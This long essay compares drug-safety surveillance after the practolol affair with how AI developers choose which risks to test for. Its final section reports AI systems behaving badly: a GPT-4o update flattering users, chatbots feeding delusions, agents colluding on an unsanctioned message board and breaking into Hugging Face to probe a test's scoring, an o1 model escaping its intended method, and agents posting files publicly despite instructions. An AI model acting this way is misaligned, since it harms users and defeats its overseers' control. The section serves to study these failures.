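Such an inquiry could have been small. If 10 per cent of users had skin or eye complications, a group of 100 users should have included about ten people with them, some of whom would have had both. In November 1974 Felix and colleagues described 21 people who had come to them over the previous two years, so some must have been attending skin clinics at about the time of the lupus report. An inquiry in the summer of 1973 might have brought the first warning forward by up to a year.

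The case for expecting a survey is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Many useful drugs cause rashes, and a lupus-like illness that improved after treatment stopped was a recognised and tolerable risk. Nobody could follow up every such report with a survey. Still, two or three unexplained immune reactions to a new drug would have been worth a little investigation, since the older drug of the same type seemed not to cause them.

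### Why practolol was not generally sold in the United States

American doctors could not generally prescribe practolol, which might suggest that a stricter regulator had seen something the British missed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stronger powers than Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal power to refuse a drug. Henninger explains in *Drug Lag* that before 1962 the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug on safety grounds, after which the company could sell it. Congress then also gave the FDA authority to judge whether drugs worked.

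The FDA approved propranolol in the late 1960s but held back other beta-blockers for about a decade. According to Henninger, it feared that drugs of this class might cause tumours. The fear had a basis, as ICI had abandoned pronethalol after finding tumours in mice. Henninger does not discuss practolol separately, so the FDA may have had further reasons for holding it back. But the concern he describes was about cancer, not harm to the eyes, skin or peritoneum.

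Americans avoided the syndrome because the FDA kept practolol out over concerns about tumours. The agency could not have refused it for causing eye damage in 1970 or 1971, because doctors did not describe that damage until the drug had been on sale in Britain for four years. From 1974 onwards, the syndrome would have been reason enough to refuse the drug, whatever the agency thought about tumours.

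This weakens the American comparison as evidence that better tests would have worked. Abraham and Davis use the comparison in their case against the British regulators. It shows that the United States set a higher standard, but not that anyone who met it would have been looking for the syndrome.

A regulator that delays approving a drug, even for the wrong reason, can protect people because it gets to see what happens to patients in countries that did not wait. Delay is the broadest test in the sense that it can reveal harms no one thought to look for. If Americans had taken practolol at the same rate as the British, scaling by population gives roughly 750 more reported cases of sclerosing peritonitis, on top of Britain's 197.

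People also die when an effective drug is delayed, and critics of the FDA often used practolol as an example. An essay reposted on Hubski cites a 1978 estimate by Wardell, one of those critics, that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. The fall in deaths in the international trial gives the figure some support. But by 1978 practolol had been out of general use in Britain for three years, and the trial's investigators had already advised doctors to use another beta-blocker. From then on, approving one of the alternatives could have saved those lives without practolol's injuries. According to the essay, the FDA did not approve timolol for preventing second heart attacks until 1981.

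Not every country can wait for others to use a new drug first. American patients were safer because British patients took practolol before them, but that protection still depended on someone noticing the harm in Britain.

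## Prescription-event monitoring: asking about everything that happened

Recording every event in clinical trials, as Skegg and Doll proposed, could reveal common reactions among a few hundred or a few thousand patients. Reactions that were rarer or slower to develop would still appear only after a drug went on sale. Mann (1998), in *Prescription-event monitoring*, reported that successful British licence applications for new active substances included safety data on a median of 1,480 patients (range 129 to 9,400). Bill Inman, who had developed the Yellow Card scheme, wanted to follow far more people taking each new drug in ordinary practice and learn everything that had happened to them. His method became known as prescription-event monitoring, or PEM.

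### From Finney's events to "recorded release"

The idea was older than the practolol affair. In 1965 Finney defined an adverse event as a "particular untoward happening experienced by a patient", which Skegg and Doll quoted in 1977. Under this definition, researchers would judge whether a medicine had caused an event only after comparing people taking different medicines.

After practolol, the idea came back in several forms, including the scheme that Morris described to MPs. Under a 1977 proposal, every doctor who used a new drug would report adverse events to the Committee on Safety of Medicines. Skegg and Doll doubted that doctors would comply unless the drug's recipients were also recorded automatically, as Inman had proposed.

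Inman's plan, called "recorded release", centred on a list of the patients on a new drug, which the Yellow Card scheme had never had. With a list, staff can chase doctors who have not replied. They also know how many people took the drug, so they can calculate event rates.

Inman was then a principal medical officer at the Department of Health and Social Security. By 1980 recorded release was still only a plan, and he left to found the Drug Surveillance Research Unit, later the Drug Safety Research Unit, at the University of Southampton. Inman (1981), in *Postmarketing surveillance of adverse drug reactions in general practice. II*, described the unit as "independent, non-regulatory", and independence was probably part of the attraction. Bad news about a drug could reflect badly on the Committee, which had advised letting it go on sale, but not on a university unit that had given no such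 advice.

A 1980s article in the archive of the New Statesman (2021) describes Inman as no longer a civil servant "and so free to speak". He used that freedom to criticise the withdrawal of Zomax, a painkiller. He said nobody had considered some 400 patients with terminal cancer, many of whom suffered severely without it. He wanted a system that could measure a drug's benefits as well as its risks, since a regulator that receives only reports of harm has little to weigh them against.

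Inman did not intend PEM to replace Yellow Cards. In *Postmarketing surveillance of adverse drug reactions in general practice. I*, he wrote that no single method would suit every drug.

### From the pharmacy to the green form

PEM depended on the Prescription Pricing Authority, an office that had nothing to do with drug safety. Pharmacists in England sent it the National Health Service prescriptions that general practitioners had written, in order to get paid. Its records therefore covered nearly everyone who got a new drug from a general practitioner, whether or not anyone thought the drug had harmed them. By the 1990s the Authority handled more than 350 million prescription items a year.

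Kiyoshi Kubota, who worked at the Southampton unit from 1991 to 1996, described the procedure in his thesis. Clerks at the Authority picked out prescriptions for the drugs the unit was studying. At first they did this by eye, and because they could reliably remember only four names, the unit could study only four drugs at a time. Computers removed that limit during the 1980s. The unit aimed for at least 10,000 patients per drug, which usually took more than 40,000 prescriptions collected over about a year, because many patients had several.

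The unit then posted a green questionnaire to the doctor 6 or 12 months after a patient's first prescription. Doctors did not know beforehand which patients the unit would ask about, so the study could not influence their choice of drug. Some companies, by contrast, ran so-called surveillance studies mainly to persuade doctors to prescribe their products, a practice the unit campaigned against.

The green form defined an event as any new diagnosis, any referral to a consultant or admission to hospital, or any unexpected change in an existing illness, for better or worse. Suspected drug reactions also counted, as did any other complaint the doctor had thought worth entering in the patient's notes.

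Until 1994 the form included the example "A broken leg is an EVENT." It explained that if patients taking the drug had more fractures, the cause might be low blood pressure, an effect on the nervous system or a change in the bones. If 80 of 10,000 patients on one drug break a bone, compared with 40 in a similar group on another drug, researchers should check whether the first drug makes people faint.

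The doctor kept the upper half of the form, which had the patient's name and address, and returned the lower half, which identified the patient only by a reference number. Staff in Southampton coded the events, the dates, and the reasons for treatment and for stopping it. They could also send further questions about selected events.

Under this system, researchers could learn of a harm even if the doctor did not suspect the drug. Suppose the unit sends forms for 20,000 patients, and the drug has given eye trouble to one in 100 of them, or 200 people. If doctors recorded 70 per cent of those complaints and returned usable forms for 52 per cent of the patients, the unit would receive reports of about 73 cases. If doctors suspected the drug in 2 per cent of the 200 cases and sent Yellow Cards for a quarter of those, the regulator would receive one card.

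If another 5 per cent of the patients had eye trouble for ordinary reasons, about 364 more complaints would arrive on the same kind of form, and nothing would distinguish them from those 73. PEM gives researchers far more data than Yellow Cards do, but they can learn little from it without a good comparison.

### The first green forms

The unit sent out its first green forms in January 1982, for two arthritis drugs, benoxaprofen and fenbufen (sold as Lederfen). Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, reported that the unit had asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients and received over 7,000 forms.

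Benoxaprofen was a hard test for prescription-event monitoring. By the middle of 1982 about 500,000 people in Britain had taken it, and the Committee had received 3,500 reports of adverse reactions, including 61 deaths. About half of the deaths were from liver failure, mainly in frail, elderly patients. In August the government suspended the drug's licence on the Committee's advice.

Doctors had reported on the green forms three cases of liver damage possibly linked to benoxaprofen, in a group where about two would have occurred anyway. Chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time, so Inman had no basis for a warning.

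This limitation came from the study's small size. About one death was reported for every 10,000 people treated, and the 7,000 forms covered two drugs, so fewer than one death was expected among the benoxaprofen patients. Doctors of all 500,000 users could send Yellow Cards. A scheme that relies on doctors' suspicions can therefore do better than PEM when a reaction is rare and severe and doctors are already alert to it.

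A larger PEM would have cost much more. Teeling Smith of the Office of Health Economics cited an estimate that following 100,000 patients on each of 20 new drugs for three years would cost £420 million a year at 1982 prices. Assuming that this would prevent three episodes like benoxaprofen in 20 years, he put the cost at £55 million per life saved. But he counted only deaths. Most of the people injured by practolol and thalidomide survived, so his figure leaves out most of the benefit of finding those harms sooner. Still, a budget on that scale was never likely, and 10,000 patients was a practical compromise.

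### Two ways to compare

Inman originally planned to compare new drugs with older ones. If patients on a new beta-blocker had more eye complaints than patients on propranolol, the unit would investigate. In practice, the unit usually compared each drug with one it had already studied.

Doctors choose drugs for reasons, so patients on different drugs differ before treatment starts. Kay (1983), who ran the general practitioners' own Medicines Surveillance Organization in Manchester, called biases "inescapable" in such studies. Researchers cannot remove them by assigning drugs at random, because the purpose is to see what happens in normal practice.

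Kubota instead looked only at people taking a single drug, and compared how often doctors recorded each event in the first month of treatment with the monthly rate over the next five months. Headaches unrelated to the drug should occur at much the same rate throughout. If the drug causes headaches soon after people start it, the rate should be higher in the first month.

Doxazosin, a drug for high blood pressure, shows the method working well. Doctors recorded headache in 17.6 per 1,000 patients in the first month and 3.9 per 1,000 per month in months two to six:

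17.6 ÷ 3.9 = 4.5

Headache was four and a half times as common at the start of treatment. Kubota flagged an event if this ratio was at least 2.5 and the first-month rate was at least one per 1,000 patients, or if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000.

A flag is only a reason to look further. For example, heart attacks were much more common in the first month of treatment with omeprazole, an acid-reducing drug prescribed for ulcers and heartburn, than in the following months. Omeprazole was probably not the cause. Pain from heart disease can feel like pain from an ulcer, so some patients probably received omeprazole for what turned out to be a heart attack.

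Scabies, a mite infestation that makes the skin itch, produced a similar false alarm with the antihistamine acrivastine. Some patients presumably went to the doctor with an itch, received the drug, and returned when it did not work. The doctor then diagnosed scabies and recorded it in the notes, within a month of the first prescription.

Kubota tested the method by checking the flags against the reactions listed in the March 1996 edition of the *British National Formulary*, the standard guide for prescribers. His results varied greatly between drugs.

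| Drug | Usable forms | Reactions in the formulary | Listed reactions that the method flagged | All events flagged | Flagged events that were known or closely related reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misoprostol | 13,775 | 9 | 9 | 23 | 12 |
| Omeprazole | 16,204 | 40 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Acrivastine | 7,863 | 23 | 3 | 14 | 8 |

Misoprostol protects the stomach lining, and its main effects, such as diarrhoea and stomach pain, are common and begin quickly. Most of the omeprazole reactions that the method missed were rare. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would produce about three cases among 16,000 people, too few to show a pattern.

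Three of the seven reactions that Kubota flagged for omeprazole (dizziness, swelling and abdominal pain) were missing from the September 1991 edition of the formulary but appeared in the 1996 edition. The unit sent its last omeprazole forms in October 1991, so an analysis soon afterwards could have drawn attention to these effects before the formulary listed them. But Kubota did his tests years later, when he already knew which reactions had been confirmed.

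### What PEM might have done with practolol

Comparing event rates in the first month with those in the next five would almost certainly have missed practolol's worst effects. Among Mann's Yellow Cards, the earliest case of sclerosing peritonitis began after 26 weeks, at the end of the period Kubota examined, and the average case began after nearly four years, so most cases would not have been counted in either period.

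Comparing early and later event rates would have done little better at detecting the eye and skin damage, because most of the Danish patients fell ill too late for it. If a few other people had developed sore eyes in their fourth or fifth month, they would have raised the later rate and made practolol look safer by this measure. Researchers could reverse the test and search for events that become more common over time, but they would need more than six months of follow-up.

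Comparing practolol with another drug would have had a better chance of revealing the harm. Suppose the unit had existed in June 1970, when practolol went on sale, and had sent forms for 20,000 patients a year after each one's first prescription. If practolol eventually caused eye trouble in 10 per cent of users, and a tenth of them fell ill within the first year, one patient in 100 would have been affected by the time the form arrived. Under the same assumptions about recording and response as before, the forms would have contained about 437 eye complaints for practolol and 364 for a propranolol group of the same size. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 100 times.

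If the unit had collected prescriptions until mid-1971, it would have sent the last forms in mid-1972, and the excess could have been visible that autumn, more than a year and a half before Wright's letter. But Teeling Smith describes the early use of practolol as fairly limited. If finding enough patients had taken two years, the results would have been ready in late 1973, several months before the letter.

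Even then, researchers could have attributed the excess to the kind of patients who took practolol. Doctors favoured it for people with asthma, many of whom also have eczema and hay fever, so rashes and red, itchy eyes would be more common in this group on any heart drug. To rule out this explanation, the unit would have had to compare patients without asthma, or write to the doctors of the patients with eye complaints. Writing to the doctors might have been more productive, because some replies would have described the unusual rash and the failure to produce tears.

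Unlike the Committee's totals, the form recorded all of a patient's events together, so staff could have counted the patients who had both a rash and eye trouble. But they would have had to think of doing so, because the unit normally analysed one type of event at a time.

Detecting peritonitis would have required a second form, because there would probably have been no cases to report on a single form at 12 months. In a group of 10,000 patients with a lifetime risk of one in 1,000, ten people would eventually develop it. If the latencies followed the log-normal pattern used for the trial arithmetic, the expected total would be about 0.2 cases after one year, two after two years, and four or five after three.

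Forms sent two years after each patient's first prescription would have reached doctors between mid-1972 and mid-1973. There would have been about a 60 per cent chance that at least two cases had begun by then, and two cases of such a rare disease in one group would have been remarkable. A warning in 1973 would have come more than a year before *The Lancet* published the link in December 1974. But this depends on most patients having kept taking practolol and on surgeons having recognised the disease. A doctor might have written only "bowel obstruction", which is too common to attract attention.

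Teeling Smith thought that one year of monitoring would probably have missed the reactions to practolol, even with 100,000 patients. He was very likely right that it would not have detected peritonitis in time, but too pessimistic about the eye and skin reactions, because a small early excess would have stood out in such a large group. Longer follow-up would have made all three easier to detect.

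### What the green forms found, and what they missed

Kubota's tables cover 41 drugs that the unit monitored between 1982 and 1994, with about 434,000 usable forms. The average of 10,582 patients per drug was close to the target, but some drugs sold too little for a proper study. The unit received 16,204 usable forms for omeprazole but only 1,371 for ramipril, a blood-pressure drug.

Doctors returned 58 per cent of the forms on average, with a range from 40 to 74 per cent. About one in nine returned forms was unusable, usually because it was blank, the patient had left the practice or had never taken the drug, or the doctor had moved. This left usable information on about half of the patients.

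Critics often argued that the missing forms made the results unreliable. That depends on why they were missing. If doctors were less likely to reply about patients who had become ill, the unit would underestimate the harm. One study found that the main factor was how many forms a doctor received. Doctors who received one or two usually replied, while heavy prescribers of new drugs often did not. This suggests that the missing patients were not especially ill or well, but nobody had fully worked out the effect on the results.

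Another weakness of the method appeared with enalapril, an ACE inhibitor used to treat high blood pressure and heart failure. ACE inhibitors give many patients a persistent dry cough. The unit collected usable forms for 15,361 people who started enalapril in 1985 and early 1986, but doctors did not recognise the cough as a drug reaction for several years, and the forms understated how common it was.

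This is probably because many people with a cough do not mention it, and a doctor who hears about it may see no need to write it down. On the green form, a doctor no longer had to suspect the drug, but still had to think the complaint worth recording. Doctors might not have recorded sore, dry eyes either, at least until they became severe. Researchers in the small zimelidine trial asked patients directly every week, which finds more of these complaints but is far more expensive with 10,000 people.

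PEM was also slow. The unit waited before posting each form, so it finished collecting forms about two years after a typical drug's launch. In the late 1980s, the unit and the Committee tried to speed up warnings with a joint project called "Red Alert". Staff sent doctors a special yellow card soon after a patient's first prescription and asked them to return it if they suspected a serious reaction. Many doctors returned it to report minor reactions or to say that nothing had happened. Red Alert doubled the unit's clerical and postage costs, and the unit soon dropped it.

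Kubota concluded that PEM had mostly strengthened or tested suspicions others had raised. He did not find this surprising, because PEM was best suited to reactions affecting more than one patient in 1,000, and good trials and Yellow Cards should find most of those within months of a launch. The practolol syndrome was an exception, as was a nerve disease that damaged the sight of many people in Japan. Doctors there took years to connect the disease with clioquinol, a drug for stomach and bowel infections. If such exceptions come only once in a decade or two, a system can run for a long time without finding one, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would detect one.

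In *Evaluating the safety of drugs*, Hobbs reviewed the unit's studies of several heart and arthritis drugs and concluded that PEM could also allay fears about particular medicines. A few alarming Yellow Cards may lead doctors to abandon a good drug, but monitoring 10,000 patients can show that the feared event is no more common than usual.

### Health records and searches without a named outcome

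Researchers later looked for ways to search the green-form data for unexpected patterns by computer. *Automated signal generation in prescription-event monitoring* studied two measures. The proportional reporting ratio compares shares of events, much as the Committee's staff did with Yellow Cards. The incidence rate ratio compares how often an event occurs over a given time.

*Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) pointed out that patients on some drugs have more events of every kind. Comparing drugs by the share of events that are eye complaints can therefore mislead. Suppose doctors record 10 eye complaints among 100 events for one drug, and 20 among 400 for another, in groups of equal size. Eye complaints are twice as common among patients taking the second drug, but researchers who compared only the shares would suspect the first, because eye complaints make up 10 per cent of its events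 and only 5 per cent of the second drug's.

*Event Monitoring and Evaluation by Community Pharmacists in Japan* notes that New Zealand ran studies similar to Britain's, and that a Japanese version of PEM ran from 1997 to 2004. By then Japanese pharmacists had started a separate scheme, recording events among customers already taking selected drugs. In Britain, PEM was later modified to also collect information about patients' health at the start of treatment. Researchers can use this to check whether people on the new drug already had more asthma or eczema, which helps with the problem that practolol would have posed.

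The Southampton unit later adopted a wider range of methods. In PharmaTimes' *A story of our times* (2024), the unit's director, Saad Shakir, called it "a broad pharmacoepidemiology unit". It had carried out safety studies of all the Covid-19 vaccines approved in Britain. Shakir expected the field to combine many types of evidence, but still described voluntary reports as the "bedrock". According to the same article, observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care, supported 17 per cent of decisions to withdraw a medicine between 1999 and 2001, and 26 per cent between 2002 and 2011.

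Many of these studies now use electronic health records. General practitioners routinely enter prescriptions and diagnoses on a computer, so researchers don't have to rely on doctors returning forms. The records can also cover many years, which is a large advantage in studying harms like practolol's peritonitis, because researchers can include people who fell ill long after they stopped taking a drug. Schoonen (2007), in *Pharmacoepidemiology of Autoimmune Diseases*, used British general-practice records to explore ways of finding long-term, unexpected effects, because voluntary reports were likely to miss them.

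Most researchers who use health records start with a particular outcome, such as heart attacks, and test whether a drug makes it more common. This is an efficient way to check a suspicion, but it would not have found practolol's syndrome before someone described it. Some researchers now search without naming an outcome. They arrange thousands of diagnoses in a tree, with broad groups such as eye disease dividing into narrower ones, and use a computer to look for an excess at every level. An illness that doctors had recorded under several headings, as they might have done with practolol's eye damage, could still stand out in the broader group.

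Chance differences are an even bigger problem here than in a trial that records events, since testing 5,000 diagnoses would produce about 250 false alarms. Statisticians deal with this by creating many artificial data sets in which the drug has no effect and recording the largest chance excess in each. A result counts as a signal only if it exceeds nearly all of these. This removes most false alarms but also makes a small, real excess harder to detect.

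Researchers still have to choose how long after the first prescription to search. Searching only the first few weeks suits a vaccine that causes fever or fits, but would miss nearly all of practolol's damage. A five-year search would cover most of the peritonitis cases, although other illnesses and drugs would make the results harder to interpret. As with enalapril's cough, a computer search can find only what a doctor entered in the record.

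## AI harms that developers' risk assessments did not name

Companies that build the most capable AI models also start from a list of dangers when they test a model before release. An *assessed risk domain* is a category of harm, such as cyberattack, for which the developer runs set tests at this stage. Developers publish these lists, so anyone can check whether a harm discovered later was on them.

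### How developers choose what to test for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its major new models for the dangers in its "Tracked Categories". Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three of these: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A danger must meet five criteria to join them:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the model's abilities to severe harm.
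- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

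Practolol's syndrome would have failed the first two criteria. Nobody in 1970 could have described how a beta-blocker would scar the eyes, so nobody could have designed a test for it. The criteria are a sensible way to ration expensive testing, but they are biased towards dangers that somebody already understands.

OpenAI also has five "Research Categories" for dangers that it does not yet know how to measure well or that could weaken its safeguards. One is "undermining safeguards", which includes a model deceiving the people who oversee it. The company checks for less severe harms outside the framework, so it can have a test for a harm that the framework does not name.

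OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". Version 2 instead promises to review the list periodically, or when OpenAI learns something significant. It also dropped persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do, which the first version had tracked, because it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now addresses that risk through investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

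The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends the older approach of treating unknown unknowns as a threat in their own right. OpenAI's promise to look for them was good, but its value depended largely on where the company would look. The 2023 document mentions following new research and watching for misuse, which would not reveal a harm that arises when an ordinary person uses a chatbot in an ordinary way.

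Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. On a page about the eight earlier versions, Anthropic (2026) describes several changes to the thresholds that trigger extra precautions. All of these changes concern weapons or the automation of AI research. Since February 2026, the policy has also required regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

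Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. One claim Anthropic defends there is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Under limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Because Anthropic explicitly defends the adequacy of its list of threats, outsiders at least have a claim to dispute.

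Google DeepMind looks for abilities that could lead to severe harm by foreseeable routes. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's framework, which expanded its risk domains, mainly by adding harmful manipulation.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess. It also has the clearest duty to look further, requiring companies to use what they know of incidents and near misses to list other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

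| Document | Version | Main risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn and colleagues) | Third version, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
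| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the Code and a Californian law. Although developers have a duty to look further, the framework covers only the four risks the Code names. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them, but the public document gives no examples.

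### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

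OpenAI described its testing a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff had run automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests for dangerous answers. Experienced testers had talked with the model. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated results looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

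Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so nobody could quantify that impression. The company relied on the model's good scores instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could not have settled the matter because, like the training, it relied on users' approval. During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers and so determines which habits the model acquires. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often enjoy agreement, so asking users whether they like a flattering model will not reveal that flattery is the problem.

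Researchers had warned of this for years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which is much the same mechanism that OpenAI later blamed.

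OpenAI knew about the problem too, and in its February 2025 Model Spec it instructed its models not to be sycophantic. But a company cannot tell from a written rule whether its model follows it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

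Sycophancy was not in the Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI had published version 2, which no longer covered persuasion, ten days before the update was fully released. Keeping persuasion would probably have made little difference, because the 2023 tests were meant to measure how well a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

The case therefore shows a gap in one company's tests. ICI's trial doctors could see a patient with sore eyes and have no reason to report it. OpenAI's testers' comments did reach the people deciding on the release, but those people had no agreed way to weigh them. It is unclear how much harm followed. The update was in general use for only a few days, and OpenAI did not publish how many people were affected.

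### Delusions and emotional dependence

In 2025, doctors and journalists described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed medical accounts, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but three months later she became psychotic again and was readmitted.

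The logs are better evidence than most drug case reports contain, since they record exactly what the patient received and when. They do not establish that the chatbot caused the illness, because the woman had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and both can contribute to psychosis. She relapsed after returning to heavy chatbot use, which looks a little like the rechallenge tests on practolol's rashes. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, so it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

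It is also possible that people who are already becoming ill spend more time talking to chatbots. A chatbot could then strengthen or prolong a delusion it did not start, which would still be a harm worth testing for.

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users:

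800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

OpenAI's figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people with psychosis would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. It also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect reliably. The clinicians it asked to judge the model's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

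OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide for future models. Its automated test scored the latest version of GPT-5 as behaving as intended 92 per cent of the time on a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version.

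OpenAI chose hard examples, so the lower figure does not mean that the older model usually mishandled such conversations. Even so, if anyone had run the test before release, a score that low should have raised questions. Such a test was feasible, and OpenAI built one within months of turning its attention to the problem.

Warnings about this harm are much older than ChatGPT. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed by how quickly people became attached to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

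Later warnings were more specific. On Christmas Day 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot companion, which encouraged him, and an English court heard in 2023 that he had been psychotic. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*. He had no cases to report, but suggested that realistic conversation with something the user knows to be a machine might feed delusions in people prone to them.

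OpenAI had itself seen signs of attachment. Its *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, a report on the model's safety testing, described early testers using language that suggested a bond with the model. One had written, "This is our last day together." OpenAI named emotional reliance as a subject for further study. When it explained in version 2 of the framework why persuasion was no longer on the list, it also said that it would keep studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being.

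Emotional dependence was therefore on OpenAI's research agenda for more than a year before the company added it to its standard tests. The warnings about delusions came from outside the company and were partly speculative until 2025. A developer could not be expected to build a test for every hypothesis in a psychiatry journal, but Østergaard's described a serious illness and a product with a vast number of users, and a few dozen test conversations would have taken little effort.

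### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company's systems. An agent is a model that can take actions for itself, such as running programs. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking ability.

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

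Every list in the table except Anthropic's included cyberattack as a main domain. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI also warned that a model able to bypass its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high level of ability triggered safeguards against misalignment.

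The same behaviour had occurred on a smaller scale two years earlier. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 describes a hacking exercise in which the target program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. Nobody outside the exercise was affected, but the model had departed from the intended method to get a better result.

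Researchers had also written about agents working together against their overseers' wishes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion between AI systems as one of its main types of failure. The EU Code lists collusion among the tendencies that companies should consider as possible sources of risk.

OpenAI had at least one example of its own. In April 2026 it gave a group of agents a shared task and told them to use only local files. When the agents had trouble passing files to one another, one of them put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Their communication was less surprising because they were meant to cooperate. OpenAI disclosed the episode only in September, and it is not clear when its staff first understood what had happened.

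Another of the September disclosures is closer to what METR found. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files.

Both the domain and the risk of escape were thus well known, but the containment failed and part of the monitoring was missing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most important training runs because it thought these were the riskiest. It had not monitored all runs in which models used tools.

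The hacking test was designed to measure whether a model can break into a computer. A different test is needed to find out whether it will attack a target that nobody authorised, and another to find out whether hundreds of agents will find a way to talk to one another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now checks whether models can contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

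OpenAI also said in August that it would extend the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November did not include a new version.

### Absent from the list, or unforeseen by anyone?

The table puts the same questions to all three cases. "Framework" means the version of the Preparedness Framework in force when the harm occurred.

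| Question | Agreeable GPT-4o update | Delusions and dependence | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone warned of this kind of harm? | Yes, by 2022 | Yes, by 1976 | Yes, by 2024 |
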